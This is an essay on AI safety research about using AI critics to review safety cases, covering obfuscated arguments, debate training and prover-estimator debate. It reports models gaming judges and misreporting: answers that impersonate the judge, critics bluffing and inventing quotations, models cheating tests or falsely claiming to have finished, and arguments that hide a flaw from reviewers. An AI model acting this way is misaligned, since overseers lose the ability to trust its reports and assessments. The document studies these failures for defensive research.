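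The other objections don't depend on how capable the models are. The risk that a model's training data included the test material has grown, since the collider case, its 103 defeaters and the papers discussing them may be in the data of any model trained after 2024. Researchers could avoid this by testing models on unpublished cases.

Testing on larger cases would help too. The full collider case has about 500 elements, but Gohar and Lutz gave their model only one claim at a time, and the defeaters in Viger's study covered nine fragments of the two cases. Neither experiment shows whether a model can follow a long argument from its evidence to its conclusion. A current model that can fit the whole document in its context might do this much better.

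Graydon and Lehman's main concern was that nobody knew how well people check a model's output, which is a different task from building an argument or looking for its flaws. They suggested comparing AI critics with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. A more capable model may make the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because its mistaken objections will be more convincing. Bloomfield found searching for defeaters with AI "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can replace actual thinking and make important issues harder to spot among minor ones.

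Viger argues that a mistaken defeater makes engineers too cautious but doesn't endanger anyone, because it creates unnecessary doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of a single defeater, but a team that has answered 200 objections from a model may feel that it has examined its case thoroughly, even if none of the objections was related to the real flaw.

### Finding objections and finding the flaw

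To help locate a false claim, a critic has to object to it more readily than to true claims. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones. In a case with 200 leaf claims, one of them false, the critic will object to about 61, which the reviewer then has to investigate. The false claim is probably among them, but each has only about a 1.5% chance of being the false one, up from 0.5% before the critic's review.

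In an obfuscated argument, the false claim is no more likely to draw objections than the true ones. A critic may raise every objection an expert would, and the reviewer still won't know where the flaw is. A critic can therefore score high on the collider test and fail completely at locating the flaw. A review that finds no flaw is weak evidence that the argument is sound unless the critic would probably have noticed one, and the experiments would have to measure that probability.

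None of the studies described here tests whether people or AI critics can find the one false claim in a case that someone built or selected to hide it. Researchers could test this with a program that has a known bug and a safety case with the false conclusion that the program is safe. Some critics would review this case, and others would review a matching case for a corrected version of the program. The researchers would record how often critics rejected each case and whether they found the false claim in the first one. Without the corrected version, a critic who objected to everything would appear to do well.

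Researchers could produce cases that hide their flaw by having a model write many arguments that the faulty program is safe, then keeping those in which a second model with the same knowledge fails to find the false claim. They would then need to test these arguments on new critics, since the second model might have missed the claim by chance. Giving some of the new critics the program's test logs would show whether the others failed because the argument was too long or because they lacked the facts to judge it.

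## Whether training for approval produces such arguments

Ordinary training can select for hidden flaws without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the answers are safety cases, an unsound one scores well whenever the judge misses the flaw.

Suppose a model writes 100 unsound cases. Ninety have a type of flaw that the reviewer catches 90% of the time, and the other ten have a type that the reviewer catches 10% of the time. The reviewer passes about nine cases of each type. If the model's next 100 unsound cases copy the mix of those that passed, half of them will have the flaw that is harder to spot. After one more round, 90% will. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that any of its cases are unsound.

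Researchers call it judge hacking when training raises a judge's approval of a model's answers without making them more correct. Such training favours only flaws that one particular judge misses, whereas an obfuscated argument contains a flaw that even a critic as able as its author can't demonstrate. Training comes closer to selecting for obfuscated arguments when a capable critic takes part, because the flaws that survive are then the ones the critic couldn't demonstrate.

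An author could follow Barnes and Christiano's recipe in order to deceive, but intent may make little difference to how easily a reviewer is misled. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test of 14 AI judges on wrong answers, with and without explanations. A plain, plausible explanation lowered the rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and an explanation written to persuade lowered it by 12.5. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models yielded more often to rebuttals containing more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct, although they gave up correct answers less readily than incorrect ones.

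### Misleading assessments without scheming

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI apply this worry to AI safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. This assessment could take the form of a safety case, a risk report or an expert's considered judgement.

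They argue that even without sabotage, honest agents could produce a compelling assessment that is badly wrong, because the research depends on tasks that people judge poorly. There are clear criteria for checking a mathematical proof, but not for deciding how far a test of honesty predicts what a model will do after release, and experts' judgements about that may be wrong in consistent ways. In the coding agent's case, G4 is such a claim because it rests on someone's opinion that the staged attempts were as hard to spot as real ones.

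Human research contains such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those in AI research would be harder to spot:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval weeds out the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- **Alien mistakes.** An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check.
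- **More correlated research.** Agents with the same weights and training data tend to repeat one another's mistakes.
- **Volume.** A larger body of evidence has more room for hidden connections between its parts.
- **Arguments people can't evaluate.** A solution may rest on concepts or patterns that no human can follow.

These reasons concern human reviewers, and they change when the reviewer has an AI critic. An AI may recognise another AI's odd mistakes and follow an argument that a person can't. But correlation gets worse, because a critic that shares the author's weights probably shares its blind spots.

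The evidence from existing models is less worrying than the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29%. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about harder tasks, where nobody can check the work simply by running the code.

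### Correct papers, wrong total

An assessment can go wrong because an individual piece of research is wrong, which Bowkis and colleagues call an output-level failure. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece is correct as far as it goes, but someone combines them incorrectly. Their example is ten papers that all suggest the next agent isn't scheming but share an unnoticed assumption.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose each paper reports one test that the new model passed. A model that isn't scheming passes every test. A scheming model passes half the time if the theory behind the test is right, and always if the theory is wrong. Each paper accurately states that its theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. Before reading the papers, the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming.

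If the ten theories are independent, a scheming model passes any one test with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It passes all ten with a probability of 0.55<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.25%. If all ten papers rest on the same theory, it passes all ten with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the chance that the model is scheming:

| Tests passed | Independent theories | One shared theory |
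|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

A reviewer who wrongly treats the ten papers as independent underestimates the danger by a factor of about 36. Ninety more papers would make the underestimate far worse, because the true risk would hardly change while the reviewer's estimate fell towards zero. Rechecking each paper wouldn't help, since none of them contains an error.

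A critic who knows about the shared theory can point to it. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique for inspecting a model's internals. Others may be unknown to the author, the critic and the reviewer, in which case the flaw is as hard to find as one in an obfuscated argument. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain, correlated sub-claims. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers simplifies this step but makes the result depend entirely on the agent's choice.

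A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the team's summary of the paper, objects that people will know AI-written research contains errors and will give it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change opinion no more than thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence.

Whether this works depends on how readers apply the discount. If the reviewer in the example triples the doubt about each paper to 30% but still treats the papers as independent, the estimate rises only from 0.25% to 1.3%, far below 9.2%. A reader would avoid this mistake by capping how far the whole body of work can shift their opinion, which is closer to what the commenter describes.

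Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought that engineers could measure part of the problem by recording which relevant situations the tests covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in them. The commenter conceded that this doesn't address correlated evidence. A third commenter compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage securities before 2008, when analysts estimated correlations using only data from years of rising house prices, so better arithmetic wouldn't have helped.

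Carlsmith is more hopeful in the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, because much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science owes much of this record to later experiments that exposed earlier mistakes. If a developer releases a dangerous model because of a mistaken assessment, the correction may come too late.

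### Approval that rises without accuracy

Researchers can measure whether training favours convincing errors by using tasks with known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study.

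Training for approval raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose slightly, so the earlier rise in acceptance came from rewarding approval.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

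| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run, out of three, in which the combined panel did best. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. Training the model to satisfy all three judges at once raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. A developer who had several different models review a safety case could therefore get unanimous approval for the wrong reason.

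Yet the errors weren't hard to detect. Zhou had the same Qwen3 judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the instructions only told it to recompute the answer. It could solve about 93% of the problems itself but tended to accept whatever answer it saw. The wrong answers were persuasive, but nothing suggests that an equally able critic couldn't have found their flaws.

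The remedy works less well when the judge can't solve the problem. On programming tasks, where Zhou picked whichever of 16 candidate programs the judge ranked highest, answering first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse. The remedy also shows only that an answer is wrong, without locating the flaw, just as a primality test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. A reviewer of the coding agent's case can't work out independently whether G0 is true, which is why the company needs the other 200 claims.

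The gap between approval and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so the size of the problem depends on how often the author is wrong. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap after training was only about nine percentage points. Results also varied between runs. With a Gemma model as author and judge, approval became inflated in three of five runs.

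### Training the critic alongside the author

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution, and her reward was the share of eight judge votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob critiqued her solution before the judge voted, and his reward was the remaining share. The same model played both roles. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, to estimate the best result the other two could achieve.

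| What earned the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The two-point difference is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, accuracy then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer working on tasks without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

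In the baseline, Alice's solutions began to include commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained it by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. These tricks were crude, and a person reading the transcripts would have noticed them. This behaviour didn't appear in the debate version, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

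In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, won almost every time and ruined the training. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. When they also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob bluffed, invented quotations from Alice's solution and put his accusations in capitals. Adding a turn in which Alice could reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

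In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend letting Bob lie and compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney. Once training ends, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob has done his job if that answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that his behaviour doesn't inspire confidence, and that a word limit could stop him from explaining a subtle flaw.

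This defence applies to a safety case only if Bob's work is finished before anyone writes the case. If a company also wants him to tell a reviewer which of the 200 claims is false, his objections need to be true. Late in training, he rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when instructed to, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from the fact that he objected.

In a side experiment closer to the problem of hidden flaws, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers available. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. So a critic can detect a wrong solution and still have trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or the reward was noisy. They didn't measure whether Bob could identify the faulty step, so the result isn't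 evidence of obfuscation.

### Better answers with a worse judge

Another team, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, got a mixed result from a similar game. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters learned to propose and criticise solutions to difficult problems from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. A weaker Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters served as the judge. The team compared debate with a version that had no critic and with one that rewarded correct answers directly.

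The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training, and with the weak judge, debate's final result fell between those of the two comparisons. But the judge got worse, mostly by rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

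The proposer could keep improving because a correct solution still had a somewhat better chance of surviving than a wrong one. Each version was run only once, and Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model was already close to the limit of what MATH can measure. In the same situation, a reviewer of safety cases would reject sound cases as well as unsound ones.

### How much a stronger critic adds

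Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study such games and published its first results in July 2026. Its method, best-of-N, involves no training. A model writes many answers, and the researchers keep the one that does best with the judge. This selection imitates some of the pressure that training applies. The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only yes or no.

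Without a critic, the programs that the judge liked best were less accurate than those chosen with less selection. Adding one ordinary critique of each program removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave almost no further improvement on any of the three kinds of task. A later comment on the post reported that averaging the judge's score over several critiques helped much more than choosing the most damaging one.

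Two of the programming problems show how a critic succeeds or fails. In the first, a walker starts at the centre of a star and moves at random until it has visited every point. The program must give the average number of steps. For a star with two arms, each one step long, the program's formula gave 6. One critic also worked out 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic said the answer was 4, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero.

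The correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to reach an end, and crossing from there to the other end takes four steps on average. The winning critic found an input on which the program fails but got the sum wrong, and the judge didn't notice. The verdict was right, but a reviewer who relied on the critique to repair the program would have introduced a new mistake.

In the second problem, the strongest critic suspected a particular search step, but the program correctly handled both examples the critic tried. The critic then said only that an input that broke the program must exist. An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument is in a similar position, with one important difference: this critic had named a place to look. Running the program on enough inputs would also settle the question, which isn't possible for most claims about how an AI will behave after release.

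### When the judge benefits from a critic

A critic who can't prove a flaw might still help if its opinion is informative. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this without any training in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026). A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it could agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same company then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, which they call consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

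| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in judge's accuracy from adding a critic (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by 35B | Programming | +7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by 35B | Maths | +2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
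| gpt-oss-120B, judged by 20B | Maths | +5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by 20B | Programming | +1.3 | −0.4 to 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Maths | +1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | +0.6 | −2.2 to 3.4 |

The team originally reported a different measure. They published these figures after a commenter objected that the original measure could make debate look better than it was.

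According to the team's preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. On programming tasks, the gpt-oss judge often failed to check. It had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Even the better judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic. Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen judge did much worse when the critic was mistaken, though those problems were probably harder too.

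A judge could deal with obfuscated arguments by trusting a well-informed critic. The critic knows that the conclusion is false, so a judge who believes the critic reaches the right verdict even though nobody has found the flaw. However, the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were free to agree and weren't rewarded for winning. A critic trained like Bob objects to nearly everything, so the judge can no longer learn anything from its opinion. Elasky and colleagues don't claim to have tested the problem of obfuscated arguments, and say that the concern doesn't directly apply to their set-up.

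### Whether critics keep pace with authors

The optimistic view is that training improves both sides of a debate and that the truth gives the honest side an advantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) supports this with an early experiment in which AI debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't see. Making a lone advocate more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, while making two opposing debaters more persuasive raised it. Models were also more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters.

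Kenton and colleagues have some evidence from actual training. They matched versions of Alice, the author, against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, the critic. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no sign of Alice outpacing Bob. Critics that didn't train alongside the author did no better than having no critic at all, and the researchers concluded that training the two together is essential. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic was nearly as good as an optimised one. The two results may differ because choosing the best of a few samples applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic may matter only once the author has learned to beat the ordinary one.

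But Bob may miss flaws even if he is as capable as Alice. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the honest debater was as capable as the dishonest one and still couldn't find the flaw. Alice and Bob are equally matched because they are the same model, so an obfuscated argument could succeed here too. If training kept rewarding wrong solutions that Bob couldn't refute, it would favour flaws that are hard for both of them to find.

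None of the experiments shows that training for approval produces obfuscated arguments, but they don't rule it out. The errors that researchers examined were mostly arithmetic slips, faulty programs and attempts to manipulate the judge, and a capable checker could find many of them. To detect the effect, researchers would need to track, as training continued, how often critics who rejected a wrong answer could name the faulty step. In separate experiments on prover-estimator games, researchers study a form of debate designed with obfuscated arguments in mind.

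The tasks also leave little room to hide a flaw. A maths problem has one final answer, which a judge or critic can often work out independently. Training on approval would give a safety case with 200 leaf claims a single verdict, so an author could earn the full reward with 199 true claims and one false one. No developer is known to train models on the approval of safety cases, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to set the reward for more and more work that lacks clear answers, because people can't read records that run to millions of tokens. Habits learned from such work could carry over to safety cases, but that is an inference from much shorter tasks.

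Length would also affect the critic. A critic who has found the false claim can name it within Bob's 150-word limit, but one who knows only that the case is wrong would have to explain why the claims can't all be right, using less than one word per claim.

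## Prover-estimator debate and its guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised the proofs in July 2026. The critic only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, which is possible even without finding the false claim, and the list of probabilities is short. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. In older forms of recursive debate, Bob lost if he couldn't point to Alice's mistake. Here Alice has to point to a mistake in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither of them can find a mistake.

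### How a debate runs

Suppose the debate is about G0, the top claim in the coding agent's case:

1. Alice says whether G0 is true. Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true.
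4. A program works out what these estimates imply for the claim above. If the result differs from the probability Bob gave before, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one of the sub-claims, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
6. When the claim is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's last estimate, by the same rule.

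Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones.

If Bob gives G0 a probability of 30%, Alice might say this is too low and split G0 into G1 to G4. Suppose Bob's new estimates imply an 80% chance that all four are true. He has contradicted himself by 50 percentage points, so Alice gains 0.5 times that round's weight. If he had stayed consistent, she would have gained nothing yet and had to look for his error further down the argument.

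Bob can also say how errors in the sub-claims are correlated. For instance, he can say that exactly one of the four sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.

### Why a hidden flaw earns nothing

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a conjunctive argument that has 100 sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have to guess and would lose 99 times out of 100.

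Now he only has to say what he knows. He gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 99%, and adds that exactly one of them is false. These figures are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She has to pick a sub-claim and say which way Bob's 99% is wrong:

| Sub-claim Alice picks | How likely this is | Gain if she says "too low" | Gain if she says "too high" |
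|---|---|---|---|
| A true one | 99% | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| The false one | 1% | −0.99 | +0.99 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Her average gain is zero whichever direction she names. She gets no starting reward either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right. If she hides the flaw again by splitting her chosen sub-claim into 100 more sub-claims, Bob's estimates will usually be off by only one part in 10,000.

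Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that the program works, and Alice can't show that any of his probabilities is unreasonable.

If Alice does know which sub-claim is false, she can pick it herself, say that 99% is too high and gain 0.99. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about flaws that only Alice knows, Irving replied that the protocol assumes Bob knows whatever Alice knows. The two can be copies of one model, and the developer can let Bob see Alice's private reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, the guarantee no longer holds. A developer would therefore need other safeguards against an author that deliberately conceals a flaw.

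### What makes an argument stable

Suppose instead that Alice is honest and knows that all 100 sub-claims are true. Bob can lie by repeating his earlier estimates of 0% for the main claim and 99% for each sub-claim. Alice can pick any sub-claim and say that 99% is too low, but she can gain only 0.01, even though Bob was completely wrong about the main claim.

Honesty therefore earns a high reward only if Bob can't be badly wrong about a claim while being almost right about its sub-claims. The number ρ measures how much small errors on the sub-claims can distort the main claim, so an argument with a lower ρ is more robust. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for every sub-claim is within ε of the truth, the probability his estimates imply for the main claim is within ρε of the truth.

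Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 60 trials favour it, and 40 do. Bob wants to cast doubt on the drug while staying close to the truth about each trial. He says there is a 20% chance that ten of the 40 favourable trials, chosen at random, are wrong. That would leave only 30, exactly half, so he gives the drug an 80% chance of being effective. Each favourable trial has only a 5% chance of being among the wrong ones, so he gives each a 95% chance of being right. His estimates are off by 5 percentage points for each favourable trial and 20 points for the drug.

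He can't improve on that ratio, because overturning the vote takes at least ten of the 40 trials. So ρ is 40/10, or 4. If only 31 trials favoured the drug, a single mistake would overturn the result and ρ would be 31.

For a conjunctive argument, ρ is the number of sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on very small changes in uncertain judgements. They note that researchers who combine many studies routinely drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

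### What honest and dishonest provers can earn

Bob's errors can shrink by a factor of ρ each time Alice splits a claim. To compensate, the rules give each stage ρ times the weight of the one before. With d rounds of splitting, the starting reward has a weight of 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, the first split 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, and the human verdict 1.

Suppose d is 2 and ρ is 4. Alice truthfully says that a claim is true, and Bob falsely gives it 80%. He then keeps his estimates consistent for as long as he can, making the smallest errors that stability allows:

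| Stage | Weight | Bob's error | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reward | 1/64 | 20 points | 0.0125 |
| First split | 1/16 | 5 points | 0 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 1.25 points | 0 |
| Human verdict | 1 | 1.25 points | 0.0125 |

Alice earns 0.025. If Bob had told the truth, she would have earned only 1/64, or about 0.016, so lying left him worse off. Correcting himself sooner wouldn't have helped. If he had returned to the truth at the first split, he would have contradicted himself by 20 points in a round with a weight of 1/16, and would also have lost 0.0125.

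In general, an honest Alice earns on average at least

1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>,

whatever Bob does. This result, called completeness, has two conditions. Her argument must be ρ-stable at every level, and she must know the right answer to every sub-claim in it. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of the questions, the result holds for all but 2γ of them.

The companion result, soundness, limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy she chooses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward to at most

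P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. If Alice is wrong about every question, she earns at most η. If η is small compared with the honest reward, her best policy is to be right as often as she can. A developer can check whether training has worked by comparing Alice's average reward with 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>.

Soundness doesn't require the prover's argument to be stable. If she defends a true conclusion with an unstable argument, she may earn too little, and the developer loses a correct answer. But Bob can still stop her from profiting when the conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say stability is needed for usefulness and not for safety.

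Arguments made stable by adding evidence are an exception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that one can replace each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. If the pieces aren't independent, the vote may differ from the original judgement, and the protocol cannot detect this. Safety then depends on someone knowing that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

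The honest reward can also be tiny. For a conjunctive argument with four sub-claims under each claim and five rounds of splitting, it is 1/4<sup>6</sup>, or 1/4,096, while the human verdict alone can be worth up to 1. Distinguishing such a small reward from chance would take very many debates.

Soundness also holds only on average over the questions used in training, so Alice may still get away with individual false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe her reward as imperfectly correlated with correctness. This limit matters for safety cases in particular because a reviewer may have only one to judge. Knowing that its author usually gains by being right is useful background, but it doesn't establish that the case is correct.

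### A good estimator that nobody can build this way

Bob's task was easy in the example with 100 sub-claims because he could give them all the same probability. In real debates, Alice may spot patterns in his errors. Suppose he gives 99% to every claim about how a program handles bad input, but only 90% of those claims are true. Alice may not know which ones are false, but she will gain 0.09 on average each time she picks one of these claims and says that 99% is too high.

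Bob is safe if his estimates are indistinguishable from the truth. This condition compares two sets of outcomes. In one, each claim is true or false as it is in reality. In the other, a computer randomly labels each claim true or false using Bob's probabilities. His estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if every test Alice can run gives nearly the same average result on both sets. The averages may differ by a small amount δ, which determines η.

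Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates exist by describing how to build them. Bob starts by treating every combination of true and false sub-claims as equally likely. If Alice has a test that tells his estimates from the truth, he adjusts them to reduce the difference, then looks for another test. They show that no such test remains after a limited number of adjustments, which grows with 1/δ². The finished Bob is a moderately sized program that applies these adjustments, consulting a copy of Alice.

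Each adjustment requires the true answers, which nobody has and which could take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the procedure "cannot be run". If someone with all the true answers wrote Bob's list of corrections, anyone could then use it. So the theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it doesn't give a way to train one. It leaves open whether ordinary training, in which Bob sees only the results of debates, would find such an estimator.

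Even the size is limited only in some respects. Bob gives a probability to each possible combination of true and false answers, and q sub-claims have 2<sup>q</sup> combinations. In the July 2026 proof, the computation he needs grows with 2<sup>3q</sup>:

| Sub-claims per split | 2<sup>3q</sup> |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 |
| 10 | About 1 billion |
| 60 | About 10<sup>54</sup> |

A vote among 60 trials has a low ρ, but Bob could not feasibly handle it as a single split. The debaters could reach the 60 trials through several smaller splits, but then the errors can multiply at each level. These figures come from an upper bound, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know how much of the difficulty is unavoidable.

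The proof also requires a Stackelberg game, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply to it. In training, a developer could approximate this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### The error in the 2025 theorem

The June 2025 version had an error in its main theorem. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen traced it to the definition of stability, fixed it, and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

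The original definition required the error on the main claim to be smaller than the largest error on its sub-claims. But it covered only estimators whose errors stay small whatever they assume about the earlier sub-claims, which excludes Bob's trick with the drug trials. He is off by only 5 points on each trial considered alone, but if he learned that several favourable trials were wrong, he would become far more doubtful about the others. The new definition covers estimators whose errors can occur together, and allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ.

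The error remained for about a year in a proof that several specialists had read. The paper's acknowledgements also thank Lean, a program that checks proofs, for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions. A mathematical proof should be among the easiest parts of a safety case to check, because every step is written down and a reviewer can test each one against the definitions.

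### A simpler successor

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published another protocol, which removes several of these limitations. It does away with Bob's probabilities. After Alice splits a claim and says which sub-claims are true, Bob can show that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit, in which case Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using chances he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there.

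In the drug example, Bob would pick one of the 40 favourable trials and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error, as in the earlier example of published papers. Over d levels, Bob's chance of following a false claim down to the judge is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, and the debaters can repeat the debate until he is likely to have succeeded.

With a ρ of 4 and five levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, and about 3,070 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. If every claim rests on a vote of 60 sub-claims, the full tree has about 778 million leaves, so running the debates is much quicker than reading every leaf. If every claim instead needs all four of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is also 4, but the tree has only 1,024 leaves, so reading them all would be quicker than running the debates.

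Bob's instructions are now explicit and don't depend on Alice's strategy. He doesn't need to know whether any sub-claim is true. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, which suits a safety case better than a guarantee that holds on average over many questions. But the protocol handles the same class of arguments as before, and a prover with a true but delicate argument still loses.

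Methods without a second debater can also require robustness. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), a judge questions one model repeatedly from the same saved state. The method works only if the answer would stay the same despite mistakes in a small share of the judgements behind it.

### How much the result changes

Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look just as long and fragile, and the new protocol doesn't solve this for the examples in the 2020 post.

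Barnes would like a protocol that determines whether the debaters would easily have found a flaw if one existed. They probably would have found one in the proof that a primality test works, but not in the claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. Stability doesn't distinguish these cases, since both arguments fail if one step is false.

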